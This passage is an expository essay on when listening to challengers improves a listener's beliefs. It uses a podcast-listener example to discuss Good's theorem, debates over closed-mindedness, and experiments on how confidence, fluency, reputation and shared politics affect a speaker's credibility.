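| Flaw found | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 | 0.36 | Do nothing | 0 |
| No flaw found | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | 0.92 | Fix the rate | (0.72 × 10) − (0.06 × 20) = 6 |

Hearing the challenger raises her expected payoff from 4 to 6. In 14% of cases the challenger stops her from acting on a false claim, and this benefit outweighs the loss in the 8% of cases where a bad objection stops her from acting on a true one. Certainty about interest rates would raise her expected payoff to 8, so the first challenger provides half of the gain that evidence could bring her at most.

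### When the listener cannot tell a real flaw from an apparent one

Now suppose that the challenger is a gifted debater who produces an apparent flaw 70% of the time, whether or not the claim is true. The likelihood ratio of an apparent flaw is then 0.7 / 0.7 = 1, so hearing one should leave Joan's credence at 0.8. If she knew this, she would fix the rate whether or not she heard a flaw, and her expected payoff would stay at 4.

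But Joan mistakes the debater for someone like the careful economist. Whenever she hears an apparent flaw, she lowers her credence to 0.36 and doesn't fix her mortgage rate. She fixes it only in the remaining 30% of cases, and the claim is no more likely to be true in those cases than before. Her expected payoff is therefore 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, compared with 4 if she had skipped the conversation. She thinks the conversation raised it to 6.

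This doesn't refute Good, whose proof compares expected payoffs using the listener's own probabilities. The result applies to Joan's actual average earnings only if those probabilities match how the challenger really behaves. With the other figures unchanged, a listener who treats every apparent flaw as decisive gains from listening if true claims draw a convincing objection less than 35% of the time, and loses above that rate.

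Misjudging a challenger is one of several ways that listening can leave you worse off. In a footnote, Ahmed and Salow cite the economist John Geanakoplos, who showed that the theorem can fail for people who take signals at face value, forget, engage in wishful thinking or cling to their opinions. Their own counterexample involves none of these faults. You glance at an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in any of 60 directions. You can reliably tell where it points only to within one place, so if it points to 53, you learn that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those numbers are even, so a bet that costs 60 cents and pays $1 if the number is even now looks good, but it loses because 53 is odd. If the hand points to an even number, the same bet on odd looks good and loses. You therefore know before you look that the glance will lead you to buy a losing bet.

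The example depends on the disputed view that people can receive evidence without knowing exactly what evidence they have received. Ahmed and Salow conclude that it is sounder to make your act depend on the answer to a question, and to look first only when looking is a way of doing that. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls the theorem's general conclusion clearly false before he examines what the proof presupposes. For Joan, the useful part of the advice is to decide beforehand which question the challenger should answer, and "Will rates still be rising next spring?" is a much better choice than "Is the host any good?"

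### Learned helplessness about arguments

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, a post on Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander describes his own experience of being persuaded by gifted debaters. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, which rewrote the chronology of the ancient world, and found it obviously correct. The rebuttals then seemed obviously correct too, and so did the rebuttals of the rebuttals. He escaped this cycle by reading other eccentric historians. Several argued almost as well as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted one another, so most had to be wrong however convincing they sounded.

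Alexander concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history, so he decided to accept what professors of archaeology believe. If somebody shows him a brilliant case against them, he agrees that it makes sense but doesn't change his mind. He defended this as correct Bayesian reasoning, because if false arguments convince him as often as true ones, being convinced is no evidence that an argument is true. In the mortgage example, this policy earns 4, compared with 1.2 for Joan's.

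He trusts his own reasoning on most other subjects, but thinks most people are right to be more guarded, since a clever salesman or politician could otherwise argue them into anything. He adds that people who never learn this helplessness are more likely to become terrorists or Velikovskians, but are also the only ones who can discover that something basic is wrong and persuade everyone else to consider it.

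The policy protects whatever belief a person starts with. Alexander started from the consensus of archaeologists, whereas Joan would start from the host's views, so she could follow Alexander's advice by nodding politely at the cardiologist and changing nothing. Alexander partly acknowledged this problem when he noted that people defend themselves by refusing beliefs that sound "weird", and that in some circles "astrology doesn't work" sounds weird.

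His method of escape is more useful to Joan than his conclusion. Had he read only Velikovsky and one critic, he would have learned little about his own judgement. If Joan listens to five persuasive people who offer incompatible accounts of why a war began, at most one of them is right, so at least four of the arguments that impressed her are bad. She can then see how far to trust being impressed on that subject, without working out which of the five, if any, was right. Mill's case for hearing opponents doesn't include this argument, which works even for listeners who cannot judge any argument on its merits.

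In *Do your own research!*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2022) argues that laypeople who investigate questions that belong to experts are likely to undermine the knowledge they already had, and that accepting what experts say is a far more reliable route to the truth. He thinks people can keep most of the benefits of lay research, especially greater understanding, if they explore a question without trying to settle it. According to *Epistemic Obligations of the Laity*, Levy took a stricter line in 2006, holding that you ought not to read an article whose content is inconsistent with what you already believe. His later position accepts one half of Mill's case and rejects the other. Joan could read a critic of heart drugs to learn what the dispute is about, as Mill wanted, while keeping her confidence in line with the specialists'. The stricter rule would serve her badly, because she already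 believes the host and the rule would keep her from reading articles that contradict those beliefs.

### Fantl's argument for a closed mind

In *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind*, the philosopher Jeremy Fantl (2024) argues that people should sometimes be closed-minded towards arguments, including arguments on controversial subjects. He counts a person as open-minded towards an argument only if she is willing to lower her confidence after spending time on it, finding every step compelling and failing to find a flaw.

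Fantl first argues that a person can know something even though she has met an argument against it and can't find the flaw. The ancient philosopher Zeno argued that nothing moves, and a reader who can't say where he went wrong still knows that things move. Fantl extends this to vaccines, global warming and the killing of President Kennedy. He then argues that if you know a fact, you should do whatever it gives you decisive reason to do. If you know that a glass contains petrol, for example, you shouldn't drink it. Finally, he argues that the fact that an argument is misleading is normally a decisive reason not to let it raise your confidence in its conclusion, since nobody who accepts that an argument is misleading asks why you are disregarding it. So if you know that Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone, you know that any argument to the contrary is misleading, and you should disregard it.

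The last part closely resembles the dogmatism paradox, which the philosopher Saul Kripke presented in a 1972 lecture and Gilbert Harman published in 1973. If I know that a claim is true, then I know that any evidence against it is misleading, and I should disregard evidence that I know to be misleading. So once I know anything, I may ignore all future evidence against it, which seems absurd. Harman answered that new evidence can destroy knowledge. Suppose Joan knows that her car is in the station car park, where she left it. If an attendant tells her that it has been towed away, she no longer knows where it is, and so no longer knows that the attendant is misleading her.

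Fantl accepts the uncomfortable conclusion for cases in which the knowledge survives, and he thinks it survives more easily in amateurs than in experts. Failing to find a flaw in an argument is weaker evidence for the argument when the reader lacks the training to find one. Suppose Joan has a credence of 0.95 that smoking causes cancer, and reads a technical article that denies it. If the article is wrong, she would still miss the flaw 90% of the time. If it is right, there is no flaw to find. Finding no flaw therefore lowers her credence only to about 0.94. An expert who would miss the flaw only 10% of the time, and who also finds none, should drop from 0.95 to about 0.66.

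The same arithmetic applies to the host's episode on heart drugs. Joan would probably have found no flaws in his argument even if it had many, so the fact that it sounded right to her is almost no reason to believe its conclusion.

### Replies to Fantl

Nathan Ballantyne (2024), in *Let Me Think About It More*, agrees that a reader may dismiss the article on smoking without finding its flaw, but gives a different reason. She is relying on having heard that informed observers agree after decades of research, and that tobacco companies pay people to deny it. Her lack of training doesn't help justify the dismissal. An amateur's sense that something is obviously true isn't based on a fair sample of the evidence, so if she turns out to be right, it is by luck. Ballantyne imagines the reader reflecting that an expert who found the argument flawless would have to change their mind at least a little,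 and that she can keep her confidence only because she hasn't studied the subject. He says this should be "cold comfort" to her.

Fantl replies that the amateur can reason the other way. She can tell herself that the argument was bound to look good to someone who doesn't understand it, that she still knows its conclusion is false, and that an expert could presumably find the mistake. He grants that she may lose her knowledge if she learns that an expert looked for the mistake and couldn't find it. But he denies that she needs expertise to have strong support for her belief at the start, since laypeople know that the earth goes round the sun and that chlorophyll makes plants green. These examples don't settle his disagreement with Ballantyne, because nearly everyone who knows about chlorophyll learned it from teachers and books that passed on what scientists agree on, which is the kind of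 support Ballantyne recommends.

Ballantyne and Fantl also disagree about what an open mind is. Ballantyne suggests that it may be a commitment to keep thinking about an argument as new information arrives, with no settled plan about whether to be convinced. Fantl objects that someone could spend a career studying Zeno's arguments without being at all willing to believe that nothing moves, and that it would be absurd to call such a scholar open-minded about them. The distinction matters for regular listening because Joan could play a challenger's podcast every month for years, think hard about each episode and never be prepared to lower her credence.

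Jeremy Fantl holds that people who know they are right often shouldn't argue with the mistaken at all, because admitting that their minds are closed will put the other person off and hiding it is deceptive. In *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind*, Miriam Schleifer McCormick (2024) agrees that we rarely have a duty to keep an open mind towards claims we know to be false, but she defends talking to the people who believe them. She imagines a good friend who loses a job, spends months alone online and starts repeating the QAnon conspiracy theory. She thinks it would be more productive to ask how these ideas came to appeal to the friend than to begin with a barrage of facts. She compares this to telling a friend you are worried about their heroin use, which nobody thinks requires pretending to be open to the benefits of heroin. In her view, leaving some of one's thoughts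 unsaid need not be deceitful.

Fantl agrees that this is possible but thinks it is very hard. The friend wants point-by-point argument and didn't ask for counselling. If you hide that you don't intend to learn anything from him, you withhold a fact that could reasonably lead him to end the conversation, like an estate agent who hides from buyers that the sellers are avowed Nazis. Fantl thinks it takes "a certain kind of empathetic charisma" to succeed without deceiving anyone. If he is right, the challengers most likely to persuade Joan will share some of her host's gifts, so she'll need to judge whether to believe them by something other than their manner.

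### Fantl's rule in the hands of a guru's follower

Suppose Joan has read Fantl and her host is wrong about the heart drug. She believes she knows the drug does nothing for most patients. The cardiologist argues that it works, and Joan can't fault the argument. She reasons that its conclusion is false, so the argument must be misleading and she should disregard it. She follows the rule, except that she never had the knowledge it requires.

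Ballantyne pointed out that on controversial subjects people are often unsure whether they know something or merely think they do. Fantl answered that every true conditional has the same weakness. For example, it is safe to serve a dish without peanuts to someone with a peanut allergy, but a cook who wrongly thinks a dish contains none can still kill a guest. He argues that the rule is true but isn't a complete guide, because working out when we know things is a separate job for philosophers.

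His answer keeps the rule true but doesn't help anyone follow it. A cook can read the label or ask who made the sauce. Joan's equivalent would be to examine her grounds for believing the host, and the cardiologist's argument is one of the few things likely to make her do so. A listener devoted to a rival commentator who says the drug works for everyone can go through the same steps and dismiss the same kinds of argument, although at most one of the two listeners can know what she thinks she knows. The rule lets both of them do this, but neither can use it to find out whether she is entitled to.

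A follower can use Ballantyne's version more easily because it requires her to look for something outside her own conviction. Joan can look up whether most cardiologists think the drug works and whether anyone pays the person who denies it. This won't help her if the host has persuaded her that all cardiologists are corrupt, as in an echo chamber. She would then need evidence that doesn't depend on the disputed experts, such as how the host's checkable forecasts have turned out.

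### Why people who have heard the whole case tend to believe it

The host's admirers might also tell Joan to discount challengers because almost everyone who has followed his arguments to the end agrees with him, while his critics have heard an episode or two. The economist Philip Trammell has explained why this pattern can arise whether or not the arguments are good.

Suppose that 1,000 people hear the opening argument for a claim, and that the full case has five rounds of argument and reply. In each round, 30% of those still listening are unconvinced and leave. After five rounds, 168 people remain, and everyone who has heard the whole case accepts the claim. But if all 1,000 people had had to hear all five rounds, and had found each one convincing at the same rate, only about 17% would have accepted every step.

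The believers will also find each critic easy to answer. The 832 people who left did so at different steps, and 70% of those who considered any given step found it convincing. Each critic's objection therefore looks like a minority opinion, even though most people objected to some step. Trammell noted that believers feel very secure in their position, because most people who have studied the question deeply agree with them and most of those same people reject each sceptic's particular objection.

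Because of this filter, agreement among those who stayed is poor evidence for a claim. The claim may still be true, since people who doubt a well-supported theory also stop reading about it. How poor the evidence is depends on why people stayed. Cardiologists mostly chose their profession before they had any opinion about a particular drug, and they have to keep treating heart patients whatever they conclude about it, so doubters don't leave the group as they would stop playing a podcast. Joan is one of the 168 herself, so she would learn the most from listeners who left, or from someone whose job requires going through the whole argument whether or not it convinces them.

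### Why test beliefs at intervals

Mill wanted people to discuss their opinions "fully, frequently, and fearlessly", and said wise people have a "steady habit" of comparing their opinions with those of others. He did not propose a schedule, and Good's theorem concerns a single decision. The case for testing beliefs at fixed intervals is inferred from their arguments and from what psychologists know about confirmation bias.

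Constant testing would take a lot of time. Ahmed and Salow point out that evidence is "free" in Good's sense only if gathering it has no drawbacks at all, including lost time and what they call "constant dithering". In the mortgage example, the first challenger adds 2 to Joan's expected payoff, and all later ones together add at most another 2. If the time each conversation takes is worth 1 to her, she should stop after two or three at the latest. Never testing saves time at first, but mistakes then accumulate, and in the agreement model each unchecked claim she absorbs can raise her trust in the next.

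A small model with invented figures adds the burden of testing to the harm from mistakes. Suppose a thorough test takes Joan 4 units of time and trouble, she picks up one new mistaken belief every two months on average, and each mistake does her 1 unit of harm a month until a test removes it. If she tests every T months, she has T/4 uncorrected mistakes on average, and her total loss per month is 4/T + T/4.

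| Interval between tests | Cost of testing per month | Cost of mistakes per month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4.00 | 0.25 | 4.25 |
| 4 months | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 12 months | 0.33 | 3.00 | 3.33 |

The best interval here is four months. It lengthens with the square root of the effort a test takes, so a test that took four times the effort should happen half as often. If each test removed only 70% of the mistakes, the best interval would shorten to about three months. The model leaves out the possibility that a test leads Joan to give up true beliefs, which would be a reason to test less often. It supports testing at intervals but doesn't establish the right interval for any particular person. Finding out whether people who revise their beliefs often are more accurate takes experiments.

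The arguments so far don't require a fixed date for testing a belief, but a fixed date keeps Joan from choosing when to test. She likes the host, so if the choice is hers, she'll tend to feel curious about his critics just after he has made a good forecast and too busy for them after a bad one. She should still respond to important news, so if the official figures contradict the host in March, she needn't wait for a test in June.

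Setting a date in advance doesn't limit a biased listener's other choices. She could pick a feeble challenger who reports a flaw only 10% of the time, whether the claim is true or false. That challenger's failure to find a flaw gives her no evidence, but if she takes it for a real test she will raise her credence from 0.8 to 0.92. She could also keep consulting challengers until one reassures her. Suppose the host's claim is false and each good challenger independently misses the flaw 30% of the time. If she is willing to try five, the chance that at least one will miss it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. So she should also decide in advance which claim to test and how many people to hear, and write down her credence before she starts. Letting someone on the other side choose the challenger would meet Mill's demand for opponents who argue in earnest.

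She also has to choose what to test. Fantl is right that it would be a waste to reopen every few months whether the earth goes round the sun. Good's theorem gives her a reason to test claims where the result could change what she does, such as those about her mortgage or her medicine, and Goldman's work on rival experts suggests giving priority to those that rest on the host's word alone. For the heart drug, she could just ask her own doctor what specialists think, since she couldn't judge a debate between them. How much inflation a country should accept to keep people in work is partly a question about values, so no specialist can settle it for her, and she should hear from people who would answer it differently.

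## Controlled experiments on what makes a speaker seem authoritative

Joan's podcast host sounds confident, speaks well, used to be a bank economist and often agrees with her. She hears all these cues together, so she can't tell which made her trust him. Experimenters can separate them by giving randomly assigned groups the same content with one cue changed.

### Confidence

*Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007) describes two experiments by the psychologist Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues on how people judge a confident witness who turns out to be wrong about something. In the first, 48 students read one of four versions of a trial transcript about a campus theft. The key witness was either absolutely sure or admitted some doubt, and in half of the versions the witness got the time of the thief's departure wrong by an hour and a half. Students found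 the sure witness more credible than the doubtful one when neither made the mistake, but less credible when both did. A doubtful witness who made the mistake was as likely to produce a guilty verdict as a sure witness who made none.

In the second experiment, 103 people compared two witnesses who contradicted each other about a car accident. They believed the confident witness until they learned that both had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day, and then they found the unsure one more credible. Tenney and colleagues concluded in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007) that people judge a source's calibration, meaning how well its confidence matches its accuracy. After two more experiments with opposing accident witnesses, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney added that people take confidence as a sign of accuracy only while they have nothing better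 to go on. Participants had used a mistake about one subject to judge the witness on another. Joan also applied her judgment of a speaker to a new subject when she went from inflation to heart drugs, but she came to trust the speaker more.

The transcripts showed every reader the mistake, but Joan seldom gets a correction like that. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) examined what happens when corrections are missing or cost something. In their first study, 184 people, nearly all students, guessed the weights of ten strangers from head-and-shoulders photographs. After each guess, an adviser named a ten-pound range, and participants could revise their guess. Participants believed the adviser had seen a full-length picture, but the researchers had invented the advisers. Some advisers claimed to be about 95% sure and others about 30% sure. Over the first five photographs,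 some advisers were right every time and others wrong every time, and participants learned the true weight after each photograph.

Participants then rated their adviser's credibility from 1 to 5. Confidence raised the ratings of accurate advisers, who scored 4.00 if they were sure and 3.67 if they were not. It lowered the ratings of inaccurate advisers, who scored 2.23 if they were sure and 2.84 if they were not. Only accuracy affected how much influence the advisers had. Participants moved 84% of the way from their own guess towards the advice of an accurate adviser, and 54% of the way towards that of an inaccurate one, even though the inaccurate adviser had just been wrong five times in a row.

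The second study, with 377 people and five photographs, varied what participants could find out about the adviser. One group got free feedback after each photograph, another got none, and a third could buy it for one lottery ticket, a steep price when nobody could earn more than two tickets per photograph. The table shows how far participants moved towards the advice.

| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Moved towards a confident adviser | Moved towards an unsure adviser |
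|---|---|---|
| Free | 72% | 63% |
| None | 93% | 60% |
| One lottery ticket | 77% | 54% |

The gap in the first row could be chance, but the other two are too large for that. Without feedback, participants followed an adviser who was always wrong as readily as one who was always right. They rated confident advisers of unknown accuracy less credible (3.54) than confident advisers they had seen to be right (4.41), yet followed both about equally.

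In the group that had to pay for feedback, a confident manner made people less likely to check the adviser. Of those with a confident adviser, 35% bought feedback at least once, compared with 53% of those with an unsure one. The adviser's confidence made no difference to how far buyers moved towards the adviser. People who never bought feedback moved twice as far towards a confident adviser as towards an unsure one (83% against 42%). Participants chose whether to buy, so the buyers may already have been harder to impress.

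These results suggest that Joan would notice if the host were very confident and wrong about inflation, because the official figures give her feedback without any effort. His claim about the heart drug is closer to the condition with no feedback, or to the one where checking took effort. Even effortless feedback may not be enough if the overconfidence is mild. In a 2004 experiment by the psychologists Paul Price and Eric Stone, people saw how each of two stock forecasters had done and still preferred the overconfident one. Both forecasters always predicted the same direction and were right 18 times out of 24, but the overconfident one claimed 15 percentage points more certainty. Sah and colleagues suggested that this gap was too small to notice, since their own advisers were 65 points apart, and that Price and Stone's participants had little money at stake. A host who claims to be 80% sure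 when he should be 65% sure will miss about seven forecasts in twenty instead of four, and Joan would have to keep count to notice the difference.

The advisers in Sah and colleagues' study communicated only in writing, so participants never heard them speak. The paper cites earlier research in which written statements of confidence swayed people most even when adviser and advisee met in person, but receiving a weight estimate is very different from listening to a commentator for an hour.

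### Delivery

The most famous experiment on delivery had no comparison group. For *The Doctor Fox Lecture* (1973), Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly hired an actor to play "Dr. Myron L. Fox", an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour. They coached him to use contradictions, invented words and irrelevant jokes in a lecture on game theory in medical education and in his answers to questions. Fifty-five psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and educators saw the lecture live or on film. Most of them rated it favourably, and one claimed to have read Dr Fox's publications.

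The experimenters took this as a sign that an entertaining speaker can seduce an audience into thinking it has learned something. But nobody in the study heard the same material from a dull speaker, or a sound lecture from the actor, so we can't tell from the ratings how much his manner mattered. The ratings might also have reflected the impressive introduction he was given, the audience's politeness or its ignorance of game theory.

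Eyal Peer and Elisha Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox Research (1973) Rerevisited*, tested several of these explanations by showing the original film to new groups of students. They reversed the wording of the questionnaire in case people were just agreeing with whatever it said, and varied whether the speaker was introduced as a world authority. The students rated the lecture highly every time. But when Peer and Babad asked them directly whether they had learned anything, which the original questionnaire had not done, they said they had enjoyed the lecture without learning from it. This is only partly reassuring about Joan, because the Fox lecture was deliberate nonsense, while her host's medical episode made sense and may have been wrong.

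When the content is sound, delivery seems to affect how much people think they have learned. In *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, Shana Carpenter and colleagues (2013) made two short videos of an instructor explaining why calico cats are nearly always female, both from the same script. In one she stood upright, looked at the camera and spoke fluently without notes. In the other she slumped, looked away and read haltingly. Students who saw the fluent version expected to remember more and rated the instructor as better prepared and more effective, but the two groups' test scores did not differ significantly. In a second experiment, students could study a written script after the video. The fluent instructor again got better ratings, with no significant difference in learning.

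Joan may use the feeling of learning to judge both her own grasp of a subject and the host's, which is why it matters for deference. If a smooth explanation of heart drugs leaves her feeling that she understands them, she has less reason to look for a cardiologist. Carpenter and colleagues didn't test whether this feeling makes people less likely to seek out an expert. The explanation their students judged was true, so the experiment also doesn't show that fluency makes people accept false ones.

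In 1982, Philip Abrami, Les Leventhal and Raymond Perry pooled earlier experiments that had varied both delivery and content. They found that an expressive manner had a substantial effect on students' ratings of a lecturer and a small one on what they learned. The amount of content had a substantial effect on learning and a small one on ratings. How good a commentator's episodes feel may therefore be a poor guide to how much listeners learn from them.

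The economist and psychologist John Antonakis and his collaborators treat charisma as a set of signals that they can count, such as metaphors, stories, contrasts, rhetorical questions, lists of three and statements of moral conviction. In *Effect of Charismatic Signaling in Social Media Settings*, Benjamin Tur, Jennifer Harstad and Antonakis (2022) found that TED talks with more of these signals drew more views and more ratings as inspiring. Tweets with more of the signals also got more retweets. However, the study did not randomly assign speakers to use the signals, and speakers who use them well may also have better ideas or more practice. A view also shows only that somebody clicked on a talk, not that they believed it.

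Antonakis and colleagues used random assignment in *Just Words? Just Speeches?* (2022). They hired temporary workers for a fundraising job and gave some of them a standard motivational speech and others a speech with more charismatic signals. The second group produced about 17% more, an effect comparable to that of a strong financial incentive. A more charismatic speech also raised contributions to a common fund in a series of laboratory games, but the effect varied with the social setting. These results are good evidence that charismatic speech changes what people do, but the experiments did not measure whether listeners believed the speaker's claims.

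### Reputation

Sperber's account of the guru effect holds that a trusted speaker gets credit for remarks nobody understands. Hoogeveen, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *The Einstein effect provides global evidence for scientific source credibility effects*, showed meaningless remarks to 10,195 people in 24 countries and varied the supposed speaker. The remarks were two three-sentence texts from a website that strings New Age buzzwords into grammatical sentences. Every participant read one text attributed to "a spiritual authority in world religions" and the other to "a scientific authority in the field of particle physics". The researchers varied which name and text went with each man, so that differences between the names or texts could not explain the result. The guru appeared in robes against a purple galaxy, and the physicist in an old-fashioned suit against a chalkboard of equations.

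Participants rated the physicist's text 0.70 points more credible than the guru's on a scale from 1 to 7, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. The physicist was rated higher in all 24 countries. The researchers had predicted no overall difference, because they expected religious people to favour the guru and non-religious people the physicist. The gap was smaller among more religious participants, mainly because they rated the guru higher. The preference for the physicist was weakest in Japan, China and India, where the guru may have looked more familiar, but the samples came from different sources in each country and are hard to compare.

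People who guessed the purpose might have favoured the scientist to look sensible, so Hoogeveen and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the first text each person saw, before they had anything to compare it with. The gap was slightly larger, at 0.83. They also checked the result against a separate survey of 117,191 people, in which people in 140 of 143 countries trusted scientists more than traditional healers.

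Seventy-six percent of participants rated the physicist's text at or above the midpoint of the scale, and 55% rated the guru's that high. The most common answer was the midpoint, which many people may have chosen to say that they couldn't tell, so these figures don't necessarily show gullibility. Participants also had nothing at stake, and giving a particle physicist the benefit of the doubt is reasonable, since physics often sounds strange and turns out to be right. They spent a median of 28.3 seconds on the physicist's text and 27.0 on the guru's, so they may have tried a little harder to make sense of the physicist's, as Sperber would expect, but they didn't remember its words any better.

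The experiment leaves two parts of Sperber's argument untested. Both texts were obscure, so it can't show that a clear remark would have earned the physicist less admiration than an obscure one. It also recorded a single encounter, while his explanation depends on the admirer coming back. And because the clothes, background and job title changed together, the experiment can't show which of them caused the effect. Another experiment that Hoogeveen and colleagues cite narrows this down a little, since adding only the name of Aristotle or the Dalai Lama made people find nonsense more profound than the same nonsense without an author.

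The result is also relevant to experts who speak outside their field. The texts used New Age vocabulary, which a degree in particle physics does not qualify someone to assess. Participants could not judge the content but still gave the physicist credit. Joan's host may get similar credit for his years at the bank when he talks about medicine.

### Agreement on other subjects

In the agreement models, Joan learns to trust the host on a subject because he shares her views on it. In *Epistemic spillovers*, Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019) tested whether shared political views make people trust someone on a subject unrelated to politics. In a task they invented, participants decided whether coloured shapes were "blaps". There was no rule to discover, so participants' own answers were right about half the time.

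Each participant first learned about four advisers, shown as pictures of animals, who were supposedly earlier participants but were really computer programs. Two agreed with the participant on 80% of political statements and two on 20%. In each pair, one adviser answered about 80% of questions about shapes correctly and the other about 50%. Participants saw each adviser answer 20 of these questions, with the correct answer shown every time. They then judged 120 new shapes, and for each one they could see the answer of one of two advisers. They expected a bonus for doing well. The experiment ran twice, with 97 and then 101 people.

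| Adviser | Share of choices, first run | Share of choices, second run | Rated competence at shapes, first run | Rated competence at shapes, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded, 80% right | 33% | 33% | 75 | 72 |
| Like-minded, 50% right | 30% | 27% | 69 | 67 |
| Opposed, 80% right | 24% | 23% | 63 | 62 |
| Opposed, 50% right | 13% | 18% | 56 | 58 |

Participants noticed accuracy, but they gave political agreement at least as much weight. In both runs, they rated a politically like-minded adviser who was guessing as more competent at shapes than a politically opposed adviser who was usually right. They also chose to hear from the guesser more often, though in the second run that difference could be due to chance.

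Anyone keeping count would have been nearly certain who was guessing. A score of 16 out of 20 on the shape questions is about 47 times more likely from an adviser with 80% accuracy than from one with 50%, by the likelihood ratio that Nickerson recommends. But keeping count was hard because the shape questions were mixed with political ones and there were four advisers to follow. Participants seem to have filled the gaps with a general impression of each adviser. Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which a good opinion of someone in one respect spreads to others.

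If participants had copied whatever answer they chose to see, choosing the most accurate adviser available each time would have made them right on 75% of the shapes, and choosing at random on 65%. The choices they made in the first run would have made them right on about 67%, so they would have gained only about 2 of the 10 percentage points available from learning who was good at the task.

A weakness of the experiment is that Marks and colleagues excluded everyone who could not reliably say which advisers were politically similar to them, which removed 57 of 154 people in the first run and 85 of 186 in the second. The results therefore apply to people who had noticed the advisers' politics. Listeners who pay less attention to a commentator's politics may be less affected by it.

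Marks and colleagues also found that participants changed their answers more often when a like-minded adviser disagreed with them. Zhang and Rand (2023), in *Sincere or motivated?*, object that participants had picked those advisers themselves, so this comparison can't show that politics caused the influence. In their own experiment, 3,206 American Democrats and Republicans judged the truth of non-political news headlines, such as one about a cardiologist who condemned the keto diet. Each then saw a rating attributed to another participant, described as a Trump voter or a Biden voter, and could revise their own. The rating was always the average verdict of professional fact-checkers, so everyone got the same good advice under different labels.

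Democrats changed their answers less when the advice came from a Trump voter, while Republicans listened to both sides equally. The Democrats' bias was the same whether an accurate final answer was worth a cent or up to $10. Zhang and Rand had expected the larger sum to shrink it, on the theory that people dislike taking advice from opponents but would put up with it for money. They concluded that the Democrats sincerely thought their own side was better at the task, though the average errors of the two parties were almost identical.

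Zhang and Rand then told participants that one party had done better in 17 of 20 comparisons. People who heard that their opponents had won shifted their estimate towards the opponents by about 19 percentage points, and those who heard that their own side had won shifted towards it by about 12. Showing Joan how a like-minded host's forecasts compare with those of a rival she dislikes might similarly correct her trust in the host. But the experiment measured what people believed about the parties after the feedback, not whether they then took more advice from opponents. The reward may also have been too small, and Zhang and Rand note that online participants may differ from the public.

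Researchers still disagree about how far sincere mistakes explain partisan belief in general. According to *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*, a 2026 Association for Psychological Science article on research by the social psychologist Tyler Hubeny and colleagues, people's beliefs depend on more than the facts they have come across. That research concerns belief in claims, so it doesn't directly contradict Zhang and Rand, who studied trust in people.

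### Believers and a healer

The participants in all these experiments had no attachment to the speakers. In *The Power of Charisma*, Uffe Schjoedt and colleagues (2011) studied something closer to real devotion. They scanned the brains of about twenty Danish Christians who believed in healing prayer and about twenty secular people as they listened to recorded prayers. The experimenters said that some of the speakers were non-Christians, some ordinary Christians and some Christians known for their power to heal. All the speakers were in fact ordinary Christians, so only the description differed.

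When the believers thought they were hearing a healer, activity fell in parts of the frontal cortex that other research links to monitoring and deliberate control. The secular group did not show the same drop. Believers with larger drops felt God's presence more strongly during the prayer and later rated the speaker as more charismatic. Schjoedt and colleagues suggested that people relax their scrutiny when they recognise an authority, and that this might happen outside religion too.

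With about twenty people in each group, the size of any such link is very uncertain, and significant correlations from small samples tend to be exaggerated. Inferring a mental state from activity in one brain area is also risky, because the same frontal regions are active in many tasks. The believers could have been paying less attention, concentrating on the prayer or resting in a familiar situation. A prayer also makes no claim that can be checked, so the scans can't show whether the believers would have accepted a false statement about medicine from the healer. But the same voice did have a different effect depending on what the listener already believed about the speaker, which fits Weber's view that charisma depends on followers' recognition.

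### A few minutes against three years

Joan has heard about 150 weekly episodes from her host, while the students in Carpenter's experiment heard an instructor for about a minute. The experiments show how a cue works when listeners first hear a speaker. They don't show whether its effect later grows, fades or is replaced by judgments of the speaker's record, and this probably differs between cues. The students in the witness experiments stopped trusting confidence as soon as they saw a mistake, so a host who is often and visibly wrong should lose listeners over the years. In the blap task, the influence of a like-minded adviser lasted through 20 rounds of clear evidence about accuracy, which suggests that the effect of agreement fades more slowly.

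Experimenters assign speakers to listeners at random, but Joan chose her host, and the listeners he put off left long ago. A charismatic manner could therefore have a small average effect in an experiment and a large one on his remaining audience, who stayed partly because of it. The effect on Joan could also be smaller than in an experiment, if long familiarity has made his voice ordinary to her.

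After three years with an audience, a host also has credibility to lose. In *Fool Me Once* (Cooper, Hamman and Weber, 2020), leaders in a laboratory game recommended joint investments to followers who knew less about the likely returns and often stood to gain less. The leaders held back some recommendations that could have profited them, to keep their credibility. Repeated dealings can therefore make an adviser more careful in a way that a single laboratory encounter can't, but only if followers find out when they have been badly advised.

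## Controlled experiments on the preference for agreeable material

Joan also chooses what she hears, for example when she decides whether to play the cardiologist's reply to her host. Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied such choices by letting people decide what to test, read or hear and counting how often they pick what suits them.

### Testing a guess with examples that fit it

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) asked 29 young adults to find the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that the numbers increase. Six people announced it without first announcing a wrong one, thirteen announced one wrong rule, nine announced at least two, and one gave no answer.

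In 1987, the psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out that proposing an example that fits your guess, which they called a positive test, can refute the guess and is often the most informative test. This corrected the many readers who had taken the earlier result as proof that people don't try to refute their own ideas. Suppose that one person in a hundred has a certain rash, and a doctor guesses that eating strawberries always causes it and nothing else does. If strawberries are in fact harmless, the first strawberry eater she examines will probably have no rash, and she can drop the idea. If she instead examines people who never eat strawberries, she will have to see about a hundred of them to find a rash that strawberries can't explain.

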